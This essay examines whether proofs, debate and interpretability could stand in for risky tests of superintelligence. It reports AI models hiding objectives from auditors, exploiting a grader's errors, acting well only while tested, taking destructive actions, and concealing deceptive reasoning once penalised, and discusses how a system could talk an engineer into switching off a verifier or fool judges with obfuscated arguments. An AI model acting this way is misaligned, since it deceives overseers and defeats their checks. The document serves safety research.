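In April 2023 SpaceX launched Starship, the most powerful rocket anyone had built, and it exploded before reaching orbit. Yudkowsky wrote that someone whose first prototype did not fly and land perfectly was "not qualified to run an AGI company", and that no other human was either. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do anything a human can do.) Several people objected that SpaceX could tolerate losing a rocket. Yudkowsky agreed that it should not have tried to get everything right on the first flight. He had meant that a species able to build a safe superintelligence on a rushed first attempt would also succeed the first time at much easier things, such as rockets.

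Paul Christiano replied that people could learn very little about this from the launch. SpaceX had not tried especially hard to avoid a failure, because failing was a cheap way to learn. He inferred from the explosion only that avoiding every failure would have raised the cost of developing Starship by at least 1%, or perhaps 10%. To use the comparison, Yudkowsky would need to know how much more it costs to succeed the first time. Christiano thought an extra 10% would be manageable for AI, but a tenfold increase would create a hard political problem.

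Christiano also repeated his objection that engineers who can't try again may still be able to experiment. A company that had to get a rocket right the first time could still test its engines and fly smaller rockets. He suspected that Yudkowsky found the comparison convincing because Yudkowsky already believed that alignment was far harder than rocketry.

Christiano is right that a launch by people who chose to accept failures doesn't show how well they would do if they had to avoid them. But under his own assumptions, avoiding failure could still take far more resources. In the same discussion, he suggested as a rough guess that cutting the chance of failure to a tenth takes about ten times the resources. If that ratio held throughout, going from a 10% chance of failure to 1 in 10,000 would take 1,000 times the resources.

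A company that plans to learn from failures still has to know roughly how bad they can be, and SpaceX also misjudged this. The rocket wrecked its launch pad, and the cloud of dust and debris spread further than the company had predicted, reaching places where people lived. Regulators grounded Starship, and it did not fly again for seven months.

### Are the failures typical?

A reader of *Irretrievability* noticed that engineers could have prevented each failure it describes by working harder on one component, but that Yudkowsky would then have had to choose a different failure as his example. Cases chosen because they failed can show that such failures happen, but not how often. Yudkowsky himself writes that space probes "succeed more often than not".

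NASA's missions of the late 1990s had mixed results. According to the Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board, NASA flew that orbiter under a policy called "Faster, Better, Cheaper". NASA lost it and, soon afterwards, Mars Polar Lander. But *Testimony of Thomas Young*, given to Congress, also describes successes from the same period. One was Deep Space 1, which tested many new technologies, including an ion engine and software that let the spacecraft operate on its own.

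NASA's record of landing on Mars is better still. Leaving aside two small probes that travelled with Mars Polar Lander, nine of the ten craft it has sent to the surface landed safely. In 2012 the rover Curiosity landed safely on the first use of a system that lowered it on cables from a platform held up by rockets. Engineers had tested the parts, but they could not test the whole landing on Earth, where gravity is stronger and the air much thicker.

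So Yudkowsky's examples make first attempts look more hopeless than they are, but that does not make superintelligence safe enough to try. If launching a superintelligence were as reliable as NASA's Mars landings, it would have about a 10% chance of killing everyone, and NASA achieved that record partly by learning from its failures.

### What the successes had in common

Knowing the basic physics did not guarantee success. The engineers of Mars Observer knew it and still lost the spacecraft. Where people relied on theory alone, as they did for the atmosphere and the LHC, they had a fairly simple question to answer and a large margin for error. They only had to show that one particular disaster could not happen, rather than predict everything that would. It also helped that they tried to choose assumptions that made the danger as great as possible, then checked whether their argument still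 held.

The Apollo Moon landings and the Curiosity Mars rover succeeded because engineers had tested most of the parts and had a good idea of how the untested conditions would differ. For example, they knew how strong gravity was on the Moon and Mars before landing anything there. American nuclear warheads have stayed close to designs that had already been detonated. In each case, the untested step was fairly small or the theory covering it was well tested. Whether AI has a comparably strong theory is a separate question, and Yudkowsky thinks a wise engineer without one would decline the project.

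The engineers who succeeded also worked with systems that could not try to defeat their tests. Gravity does not change as a spacecraft nears the ground, and nitrogen nuclei react the same way whether or not physicists are studying them. An AI might behave well only while it is being tested, so it could pass a rehearsal perfectly without being safe.

Apollo was extremely complicated, but NASA could have tried again after a failed landing. Physicists could assess the danger of a fire in the atmosphere, which would have been irreversible, by comparing two rates. Unlike any of these successes, superintelligence would combine Apollo's complexity with the risk of an irreversible failure.

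## Could theory or mathematical proof take the place of the test?

The physicists who ruled out a fire in the atmosphere had a theory of how very hot air behaves and something close to a proof that, if the theory was right, the fire would die out. A theory predicts what a system will do in conditions nobody has tried, and a proof shows that a conclusion must be true if certain assumptions are. People who want to avoid a lethal test of superintelligence have looked for both.

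### A guarantee in three parts

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, sets out a well-known plan for proving that an AI is safe. The plan has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right.

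Suppose an AI controls the sluice gate of a reservoir. The world model is a simple sum for each hour, in centimetres of water:

level next hour = level now + inflow − release

The engineers assume that the river adds between 0 and 3 cm an hour, and that the gate can release up to 5 cm. Their specification is that the level must never go above 1,000 cm, the top of the dam. The AI proposes a release each hour, and the verifier allows it only if:

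level now + 3 − release ≤ 1,000

If the level is safe now and the release passes this check, the level will still be safe in an hour, even with the largest inflow. The same reasoning applies to every later hour. The AI can always find a release that passes, because the gate can let out more water than the river brings in. So if the world model is right, the reservoir will never overflow.

The engineers reached this conclusion without running the AI or knowing anything about its aims. Testing would have given them much less assurance. By the rule of three, nearly three and a half years (30,000 hours) without an overflow would not rule out a risk of 1 in 10,000 per hour. At that rate, the reservoir would have about a 58% chance of overflowing within a year.

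They also didn't need to predict the weather, because the proof holds for any inflow up to 3 cm. The Los Alamos physicists used the same method when they exaggerated the danger at each step. Dalrymple and his co-authors also allow for world models that give probabilities, in which case the verifier proves an upper limit on the chance of harm.

### Where the guarantee can break

A landslide might push 8 cm of water into a full reservoir in an hour. The dam would then overflow even with the gate fully open. The proof would still be valid, but its world model wrongly assumed that water couldn't enter that fast.

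The specification could fail even if the model were perfect. The AI could meet the specification by emptying the reservoir and leaving a town without water, or by releasing a surge that drowned people downstream. Engineers could forbid both outcomes only if they thought of them first. The makers of Yudkowsky's smiling AI had the same problem.

The verifier might contain a bug or fail to find a proof. A water system with 100 gates, each open or shut, has about 10³⁰ possible settings, far too many to check one by one.

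A superintelligence could also act in ways the model leaves out. The reservoir model contains water and a gate, but no engineers. An AI that persuaded an engineer to switch off the verifier could flood the valley without contradicting the theorem, which covers only releases that pass the check. To rule out such actions, the model would have to describe how the AI might influence people and how it might use technology nobody has invented yet. The specification would have to define harm precisely enough for a computer to use, with no loophole that a much cleverer system could find.

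Dalrymple and his co-authors suggest having AI help to write world models in a form that people can inspect, and they expect guarantees to be easier for narrow uses. This approach has an advantage over testing the whole system. For example, engineers can safely measure a river's flow and use the measurements to draw conclusions about a dam without putting it at risk. But a world model for a superintelligence would depend most on what the system could do to us, which people can't measure safely.

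The formula that Ord and his colleagues used for safety reports applies to these guarantees too. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of catastrophe is below one in a million if the world model is right. If there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, and a 10% chance of catastrophe in that case, the total risk is about one in a thousand, and a better verifier would hardly change it.

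### Proofs that nobody has understood

Verification has advanced more than any other part of the plan. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by an AI, some with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that this proof came with a Lean certificate, but that hardly anyone had yet understood any of the proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the conjecture for years, could not read the paper without help from AI.

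A sound proof checker rejects any invalid step, however clever the AI that wrote it, so people could accept safety proofs from an AI they don't trust. They would have to trust the checker, which can be a fairly small program, and understand the statement that the AI has proved, but they wouldn't have to follow the argument.

The statement was comparatively easy to understand in this case. Mathematicians had written down the Unique Games Conjecture long before the AI proved it, and it concerns abstract problems, so nobody had to ask whether a model matched the real world. No one has written a comparable statement that a superintelligence will not harm people. Even if an AI proved in millions of lines that a design satisfies some formula, people would still have to decide whether the formula meant they were safe.

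### What Yudkowsky wants from mathematics

This is close to Yudkowsky's reason for saying that mathematics can't prove an AI safe, even in principle. Dalrymple and his co-authors could agree, since they promise a guarantee only relative to a world model. They disagree with him about whether people could build a model good enough to rely on.

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky refuses to explain again why MIRI published mathematical papers, saying only that mathematics has uses besides proving things certain and supplying formulas to turn into code. His dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018) explains more. It describes people who want to send a rocket to the Moon before anyone understands orbits. Their mathematicians are working out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth. A critic objects that nobody plans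 to reach the Moon by cannon. The mathematicians know this, but they are studying the cannonball because they can't aim a rocket if they can't solve the simplest case.

One of MIRI's results shows that such work can find a problem with an AI design without anyone building the AI. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an imaginary AI that would build a successor only if it could prove that the successor's actions would be safe. If the successor also acts on proofs, the first AI has to trust that whatever the successor proves is true. But Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, implies that a consistent system of mathematics can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. The first AI could approve a successor that used a weaker system, but that successor would need a still weaker one, and so on. This was an obstacle to the simplest version of the suggestion in Yudkowsky's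 2006 draft that an AI might use proof to keep its goals.

Yudkowsky also thinks careful engineering can't make up for a missing theory. In *Irretrievability* he imagines asking an aerospace engineer to use NASA's methods to build a contagious virus that safely stops people ageing. The engineer would refuse, because a space probe begins with a design that ought to work for reasons scientists already understand, and nobody has such a design for the virus. Yudkowsky believes scientists understand ageing much better than anyone understands what happens inside a language model. He suggests 19th-century metallurgy as a politer comparison for AI than alchemy. Metallurgists of that time knew from experience which recipes made good alloys but couldn't predict the crystal structure of a new one.

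### Three ways to study a future system

Geoffrey Irving is more hopeful that people can develop the missing theory. He left the UK's AI Security Institute and co-founded Resolution, which researches how to align superintelligence. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he described three ways to get evidence about superintelligence before it exists.

AI companies mostly study their most advanced models. These resemble future systems more closely than older models do, but they are not superintelligent, and Irving thinks some problems won't show up in them. For example, human debaters can argue for hours and cover hundreds of points, but when current models debate each other, they lose track of the argument after a few turns. An experiment with them would therefore miss a problem that appears only in long arguments.

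Researchers can also run a small experiment that deliberately includes an obstacle they expect to meet later, such as people being much weaker than the AI whose work they judge. Irving gives an example from the board game Go. A program that trains long enough against one fixed, weak opponent learns tricks that beat that opponent, but then loses badly to a strong one. Irving, once a fairly strong amateur, noticed that his own play got worse when he played too many weak opponents. Researchers don't need a superintelligence to study what happens when a learner becomes more capable than its judge.

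The third way is to describe the future system mathematically. Irving would start with an AI that has a large store of superhuman rules of thumb, many of which it can't explain, and ask whether a given method of supervising it would reliably reward good work. He says nobody can currently prove, even in a simplified setting, that any method in use would keep working as AI grows more capable.

Such a model might distinguish between two kinds of training method. In one, an AI that starts out nearly good enough helps to supervise its own training and improves with each round. The other eventually leads to bad behaviour, however good the AI is at the start. Experiments on early versions might look promising in both cases, so Irving wants a theory that companies could use to work out which kind of method they have.

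Theory might also explain findings that researchers have so far only collected. Irving mentions work by David Africa at the institute showing that training a model to be consistent could make its written reasoning harder to read. In another paper, much lighter training avoided this. A theory of how a model's traits are connected might have predicted both results, and might predict which traits would survive as the model became superintelligent. Irving says hardly any such theory exists.

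He hopes to show that one method fails in a simplified setting and another succeeds, so that companies can try the better one on real models. He does not expect theory to give them a finished design. A failure may often be more informative than a success. If a method fails even under simplified assumptions that favor it, there is good reason to distrust it, whereas a proof that it works is only as reliable as its assumptions about superintelligence.

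Irving thinks AI companies do so little theory because experiments have worked so well for them. Resolution is betting that AI can speed up theory more than other research, since a computer can check a proof automatically. Even so, time may be short, because Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years. He also thinks the methods that work may be two to ten times slower than those that don't, which would make them unattractive to companies racing each other.

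### Debate

Irving has studied one problem longest, which is how to judge work that people can't check for themselves. Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people do this. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) gives the example of an AI that writes a long report on public policy or scientific experiments. People who don't understand the science can't tell whether the report is right, so they can't reward the AI for getting it right.

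In 2018 Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AIs to debate a question in front of a human judge, with each trying to win. They hoped that lying would be a losing strategy, because the other AI could expose the lie.

Suppose two AIs have read 1,024 receipts, and the judge has time to read only one. One AI states the total, and the other says the total is wrong. The first AI then has to give a separate total for each half of the pile. If the original total is wrong, at least one of these must be wrong too, or they won't add up to it. The second AI picks the half with the error, and the first has to divide it again. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single receipt, which the judge can read. Twenty rounds would be enough for a million receipts.

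In this way a judge can settle a question far too large to check directly, and mathematicians have proved general versions of this result. Their proofs draw on the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are, where checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. In the 2018 version, the honest AI might have needed an impossible amount of computing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) gives versions in which the honest AI can win with a modest amount, even against an opponent that uses vastly more.

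Some evidence suggests that debate helps people too. In a 2023 experiment by Michael and his colleagues, judges answered questions about stories they hadn't read in full. They were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people who knew the story, compared with 74% after hearing one person argue for an answer that was wrong in half the cases. After a debate, the judges were still wrong in about one case in six.

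### Flaws that neither side can find

The honest AI won the argument about the receipts because it knew which half contained the error. Experiments at OpenAI in 2019 showed what can happen when an honest debater doesn't know where the error is. Beth Barnes asked people to debate answers to physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the physics. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues write in *Writeup* that the wider aim was to get correct answers from experts without the judge being an expert.

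The researchers looked for ways a dishonest debater could win, then changed the rules to prevent them. For example, they added cross-examination, which made it harder for debaters to contradict themselves unnoticed. Eventually they found a strategy they couldn't stop, in which the dishonest debater made a long, complicated argument that sounded right but contained a mistake neither debater could locate. The honest debater could say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest one would answer that an opponent who really knew of a mistake should be able to point it out.

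Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and on the evidence available to both debaters, each step is 99.9% likely to be true, independently of the others. Neither debater would bet against any single step. But the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%, so the argument probably contains a false step. A judge who checked only a few steps would probably miss it.

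The judge can't solve this by rejecting every long argument that someone complains about, because a dishonest debater could then defeat a sound argument by insisting that it contained a mistake somewhere. The judge couldn't distinguish that false complaint from a true complaint about a bad argument.

Obfuscated arguments prevent a general guarantee because the mathematical results on debate assume that the honest side can find a flaw when there is one. Irving expects a similar problem in other kinds of scalable oversight, such as amplification, where AIs help a person answer a hard question by answering many smaller ones. A superintelligence would be better than people at finding flaws, but it could also construct harder arguments, and it might still find evidence for a false claim more easily than evidence against it.

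The human experiments revealed this problem before anyone had a theory of it, which supports Irving's case for small experiments. Irving has since written that later experiments on scalable oversight were too weak to detect it. In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a form of debate that avoids the problem if, roughly, tiny errors in judging the steps don't change the final answer. Irving said in 2026 that there was still no good solution.

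### A safety argument based on debate

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where Irving was then working, published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* in 2025. The paper shows that a convincing argument would need much more than debate. It is an early example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In this case, the AI would do research inside an AI company, and the danger is that it would sabotage that research, perhaps by reporting false results.

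The argument rests on four claims: that the AI has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it will stay about as honest once people start using it, and that the work can tolerate some mistakes. UK AISI says the claims about honesty would require a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human judgements, and a guarantee that training explores enough possibilities. An AI that never tried certain arguments during training, whether by accident or on purpose, could become good at a limited version of debate without learning to be honest.

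Even a theorem that honesty can always win wouldn't show that the trained AI is honest, because dishonesty might sometimes win too, and training might not find the honest strategy. The argument therefore also relies on developers continuing to train the AI while people use it, to correct new faults as they appear.

This approach works only when mistakes are survivable. An AI that was honest in 99.9% of 10,000 research tasks would still be dishonest in about ten, and its colleagues might catch most of the damage. If one dishonest act could give it control of the world, the same figure would be useless. The institute therefore limits its claim to work where the stakes are low. The approach could still make weaker AIs more useful as research assistants, but a series of small research tasks might end in a design for superintelligence, where the stakes would be high.

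### When judges make the same mistake

Yudkowsky and Irving argued publicly about debate in August 2026 at ILIAD, an AI alignment conference. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), they spoke for 90 minutes and began by listing their disagreements. Yudkowsky said that today's institutions, or any much like them, probably could not align a superintelligence. Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed. They went on to discuss Resolution's plans and then, at length, scalable oversight.

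In *Cat-Belling Problems*, Yudkowsky (2026) gives his own account of that discussion. He kept asking Irving what would happen if the judges tended to make the same mistakes. He then asked Irving to imagine judges who decided everything by tossing a coin. Debate clearly wouldn't work with them, even though coin tosses have no systematic bias, so Yudkowsky asked what other property real judges would need. Irving called it a good question and said he might have to get back to him.

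Shared mistakes can make a majority vote less reliable than a single judge. Suppose each of 101 judges independently has a 60% chance of being right about some step. The majority will then be right about 98% of the time. But if a step is misleading enough that each judge has a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, and adding judges will make an error more likely.

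The debaters could also look for such steps. Suppose the majority of judges is wrong about only 1% of steps, and a dishonest AI can choose from 500 steps, any of which would win it the debate if the majority accepted it. If the mistakes are independent, there is a 99.3% chance that the majority would be wrong about at least one of them. A high average score on ordinary questions would therefore be weak evidence that the AI could not fool the judges.

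One commenter on the essay pointed out that a coin is unbiased in the sense that it favours neither side. How it lands has no connection with the truth. This suggests, in answer to Yudkowsky's question, that the judges have to lean towards the truth on every kind of step that could decide a debate. But that restates the requirement without showing that people can meet it. Irving has himself written that systematic human bias could break debate even before any problems with training arise.

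A less demanding approach would assume only that people are usually right about ordinary questions. The system would then have to recognise when a debate had moved too far from such questions, and report that it was unsure. Reporting uncertainty would be safer than giving a confident wrong answer, but if the system did so on most questions about superintelligence, debate would be of little use for aligning one.

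Yudkowsky cites history as evidence that groups are bad at judging arguments. He says the funder Open Philanthropy offered prizes for essays that challenged its forecasts about AI, and gave them all to essays arguing that powerful AI was further away or less dangerous than it had assumed. He thinks these essays were wrong, and that most people recognise the right argument only after overwhelming evidence. A commenter replied that people may have rejected a correct argument because it was presented badly, and that debate would train AIs to find a version judges could follow. The commenter added that mathematicians mostly settle questions by argument, and that this works fairly well.

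Mathematics works better than most subjects because people can make its steps precise enough to check. With the proof assistant Lean, a computer can check them without the biases of a human panel. If people could turn every important question about a superintelligence into a theorem, bad judges would matter much less, but people would still need judgement to decide whether each theorem described the real world.

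Another commenter thought it unfair to blame debate for bad judges, because bad judges would threaten any plan. Even if people did all the alignment research themselves, someone would still have to choose between their proposals. The commenter therefore wanted to assume an unusually wise and careful judge and ask whether debate would help that person work faster. The commenter suggested that Yudkowsky might be such a judge, since he has learned things from reading other people's arguments. Yudkowsky answered that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would be clever enough to fool him about whether it had.

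The commenter is right that every plan needs good judges, but the danger Yudkowsky identifies in his reply is much greater when AIs make the arguments. Human researchers can mislead one another, but they aren't far more intelligent than the people judging them, and nobody has trained them on thousands of examples of what a judge will accept.

### The hard step

Yudkowsky drafted most of *Cat-Belling Problems* in 2021. Its title comes from an Aesop fable in which mice agree that a bell around the cat's neck would warn them when she was coming. Then an old mouse asks who will put it on. Yudkowsky thinks plans for aligning superintelligence often have a step like putting on the bell, and that their inventors spend their time on easier steps.

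His main example is a man on a 1990s mailing list who had designed a spaceship engine that needed nothing to push against. Weights sped up and slowed down as they went round inside a wheel, supposedly pushing the ship forwards. When people pointed out that the forces would cancel, he said he had added secret "compensators" and had a spreadsheet to prove that they worked. People could know that the spreadsheet contained a mistake without seeing it, because every interaction in known physics conserves momentum, so any combination of them must too.

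Yudkowsky's question to Irving was meant to work the same way. If debate gets reliable answers from unreliable judges, he wants to know which part of debate makes the answers reliable. He also warns that a complicated plan can seem to work only because its inventor kept changing it until the remaining mistake was too hard to see.

The comparison with momentum is imperfect. A judge can learn the total of a thousand receipts by reading one, so a system can give people knowledge they couldn't have gained alone. cousin_it, a commenter on LessWrong, argued that people are entitled to ask which step breaks a rule only if they can name a rule that every step seems to obey. Yudkowsky has no such rule showing that debate must fail. He accepts that people can demand too simple an answer, as a lawyer would by asking exactly when a monkey first gave birth to a human. His question still shows that debate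 depends on good judgement at the points where an argument is decided, and its supporters have not yet shown how to get it.

Yudkowsky makes the same complaint about plans to have AI solve alignment. Developers can easily check that an AI is becoming more capable, but he knows of no published method for checking that its advice on alignment is honest and correct. He compares these plans to a perpetual motion machine that the physicist Richard Feynman once examined for a possible investor. The half already built worked as far as anyone could test it, but the impossible component was in the half the inventors still wanted money to build.

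Some people who are trying to solve the problem also depend on that unfinished half. Christiano, who helped invent debate and joined OpenAI's board in 2026, thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He hopes that AIs will find the solution while AI is improving very quickly, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Computer-checked proof would make part of the AIs' work safe to accept, because people wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote it. But people would still have to judge for themselves whether the AIs had proved the right thing.

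## Could looking inside the system take the place of the test?

Two systems that behave identically in every test may still differ inside. One may aim to help people, while the other behaves well only until it can take over. If people could see that difference, they could discover the AI's plan before it acted. They would then survive a failure that would otherwise have killed everyone, and could study it. Santos-Grueiro's proof that no test can separate certain pairs of systems doesn't rule out finding such a difference by looking inside, because it covers only what evaluators can learn from behaviour.

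Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained model. Developers can find jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its rules, only by trying things until one works. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei suggested that looking inside the model might let them block all jailbreaks systematically.

James Henry (2026) argues in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that a model can defeat testing by behaving differently when people watch it, but that this doesn't obviously defeat an instrument that reads its computations. Nobody seems to have used such an instrument to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and did not find the word "interpretability". The investigators relied mainly on what the agents had written, some of which was faked, and they couldn't run the main model again. Interpretability tools might not have helped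 much. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in December 2025 that most such tools struggle with large models carrying out long tasks.

Developers already have access to every number in their models, but they don't know what most of the numbers mean. Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, compares this to the study of a worm with 302 neurons. Biologists have had a complete diagram of the worm's wiring since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does.

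### Training a probe

A language model processes text through a series of layers. Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download, has 80 layers, and each produces 8,192 values, called activations, for every word or part of a word. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one fact from these activations.

Suppose researchers want a lie detector. They collect 1,000 honest statements from the model and 1,000 lies that they told it to tell, and record the activations at one layer each time. A computer then looks for weights that give the lies a score above zero and the honest statements a score below zero:

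score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₈₁₉₂a₈₁₉₂ + b

Here each a is an activation, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. The model itself doesn't change. Finally, the researchers test the probe on statements they had held back. Neel Nanda, who leads the team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

If the probe does well on the held-back statements, the activations contain something that separates these lies from these honest statements, but it might not be dishonesty. The model lied because researchers told it to, so the probe may have learned to recognise a model following that instruction, much as the neural network in Yudkowsky's story learned to recognise cloudy weather instead of tanks. And nobody can train a probe on activations collected from a superintelligence that is really planning to take over.

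When lies are rare, even an accurate probe can raise mostly false alarms. If one statement in 10,000 is a lie, a probe that catches 99% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest statements will produce 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones per million statements.

### Breaking activity into features

Researchers have to decide what a probe should look for before they train it. Feature methods can turn up things that nobody thought to look for. A model represents many more concepts than it has values in a layer, so each value plays a part in many concepts and means little by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It learns a long list of patterns, called features, and rewrites the activations at each moment as a sum of a few of them:

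activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a pattern and each f is that pattern's strength, which is zero for nearly all features at any one time. Training rewards the network for reproducing the activations accurately and penalises it for using many features at once. Researchers then name a feature by reading the passages in which it is strongest. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of part of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists features named "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

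An active feature shows that the model is representing something like the concept the feature is named after. A model writing a crime novel may have an active concealment feature without concealing anything. Researchers can learn more by strengthening or weakening the feature, since a change in behaviour shows that it affects what the model does. But the features together only approximate the model's internal activity, so a list of harmless features can't show that the activity they leave out is harmless.

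### Looking for a planted aim

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find a hidden objective in a model. They trained the model to exploit errors in the program that graded its answers. For example, the model learned from documents they wrote that the program gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. They also trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

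Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found the objective. Those three had the model's internal numbers and its training data, while the fourth could only talk to it as a customer would. The successful teams used feature methods, but they also questioned the model and searched the training data, which included the documents about the grader's errors, so the exercise can't show how much looking inside contributed. If a model had gone wrong by accident, its training data would probably not contain a description of the fault.

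The organisers knew the right answer, so they could tell whether a team had succeeded. The same was true when AI agents did the searching. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published later that year, reports that its agents also uncovered a planted goal.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared the tools more systematically. The researchers planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and the researchers counted it as a success if any guess was right.

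| What the agent could use | Did it look inside the model? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | No | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many attempts to make the model write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many answers whose opening words another AI chose | No | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus a change to the activations meant to make the model honest | Yes | 22.3% |

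The other tools that look inside the model did better than the one in the table, but none matched the top three. On the easiest models, the five tools of this kind raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any kind of model.

Some of this may be the investigating agent's fault. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could turn up good evidence that the agent then ignored, mistook for noise or failed to interpret, so a better agent might get more out of the same tools.

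A reader of a 2025 essay by Nanda gave another reason why studies like this might overstate how well outside methods work. Companies put much more work into making a commercial chatbot seem friendly than researchers put into an experimental model, so a chatbot's words may reveal less about it, and its internals might be the more reliable guide. AuditBench offers little support for this idea, because the gains from inside tools disappeared in the models trained most strongly not to confess.

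### Audits without an answer key

Companies also use these methods on models in which nobody has planted anything. In 2025 Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4 before releasing it, looking for hidden goals and for signs that it only pretended to be aligned. The company believed it understood this model's alignment better than that of any earlier model. But nobody knew beforehand what problems the model had, so there was no way to count the ones the audit missed.

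The 2026 audits produced more specific findings. *Section 4a*, another summary of the Mythos Preview report, says that features for rule-breaking and concealment were often active while the model misbehaved, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of this. In June Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that its internals indicated it knew at the time they were wrong.

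In these cases investigators had already seen the model misbehave, and they used its internals to judge whether it had made an innocent mistake. Finding a plan that has not yet affected behaviour is harder, because they don't know where to look. The Mythos Preview audit found no coherent misaligned goals, which could mean that there were none or that the tools missed them.

Written reasoning is much easier to inspect than activations. Nanda thinks a model working at the limit of its abilities probably needs to write down its intermediate steps, which would make it harder to keep a plan out of its written reasoning. However, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several of the properties that let people oversee models through their actions and written reasoning are weakening.

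### What happens when developers train against a detector

Yudkowsky objected in 2022 that training an AI until a detector stops finding bad thoughts will partly improve the AI's thoughts and partly make the bad ones harder to detect. OpenAI saw something similar in a model's written reasoning. When it penalised the model for deceptive thoughts, the model stopped writing them down but kept misbehaving.

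Suppose that 30 out of 100 models are misaligned, and that a detector flags 27 of them and none of the aligned ones. If the developers discard the flagged models, 3 of the remaining 73 are misaligned, or about 4%. If they instead train each flagged model until the detector stops flagging it, and in four cases out of five this only hides the fault, about 25 of the 100 models will be misaligned and the detector will flag none of them. The four in five is invented, but any figure above about one in 24 would make a model that passes the detector more likely to be misaligned than if the developers had discarded the flagged models.

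Joe Carlsmith draws the same distinction in a 2025 essay on giving AIs safe motivations. Developers can train a model on a deception detector, or keep the detector out of training and use it only to check the result. If they keep changing the training until the model passes the check, they may still select a model that hides its aims, but he thinks this is much less likely than if they train on the detector directly. So Yudkowsky's objection has an answer, provided that developers under pressure to release a model leave their best detector out of its training.

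Yudkowsky also argued that if people learned that a moderately capable AI was planning to kill them, they still wouldn't know how to build a more capable one that wasn't. One company might refuse to run the AI, but he expected a competitor to build its own about two years later.

Even if this objection is right, the detector could still prevent the first disaster. The discovery might also persuade governments to stop the competitor. Another reader of Nanda's essay doubted this, because outsiders may be hard to convince that an AI is deceptive when the only evidence comes from its internals and it has not yet done anything wrong.

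### How thorough would the search have to be?

Nanda once thought that interpretability was a realistic way to make safeguards highly reliable, because an AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he rejects this view because it holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability, which has equally deep problems. Interpretability tools make errors even when the AI isn't trying to hide anything, and researchers usually have no known correct answer to check their results against.

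It is also very hard to prove that something is absent. If a search finds no deception, researchers have to know that they haven't simply missed it. We can work out how good the search would need to be. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a system is misaligned, that the search finds the fault in a misaligned system with probability c, and that it never raises a false alarm. After a search that finds nothing, the chance of misalignment is:

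0.3(1 − c) / (0.3(1 − c) + 0.7)

A search that catches 90% of faults leaves about a 4% chance of a missed fault, and one that catches 99% leaves about 0.4%. To reduce the chance to 1 in 10,000, the search would have to catch about 99.98% of faults.

Researchers can plant faults in a system and measure how often a search finds them. These trials kill nobody, which is a great advantage over testing under lethal conditions. By the rule of three, though, researchers would have to find about 13,000 independent planted faults in a row to show that the search is reliable enough. AuditBench has 56 models, and its best set of tools failed in 42% of investigations. Even a perfect record would count only if the planted faults were as hard to find as the real ones.

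One reader suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, including any deception hidden in it. Another replied that existing explanations account for at most about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they describe.

Nanda still wants interpretability as one layer among several, because it may catch some systems that get past behavioural tests. He expects this to help most with AI that is powerful but not yet superintelligent. He sees no reliable safeguard for superintelligence without a breakthrough. People would have to hold off building it, get AI researchers to find better methods first, or "roll the dice".

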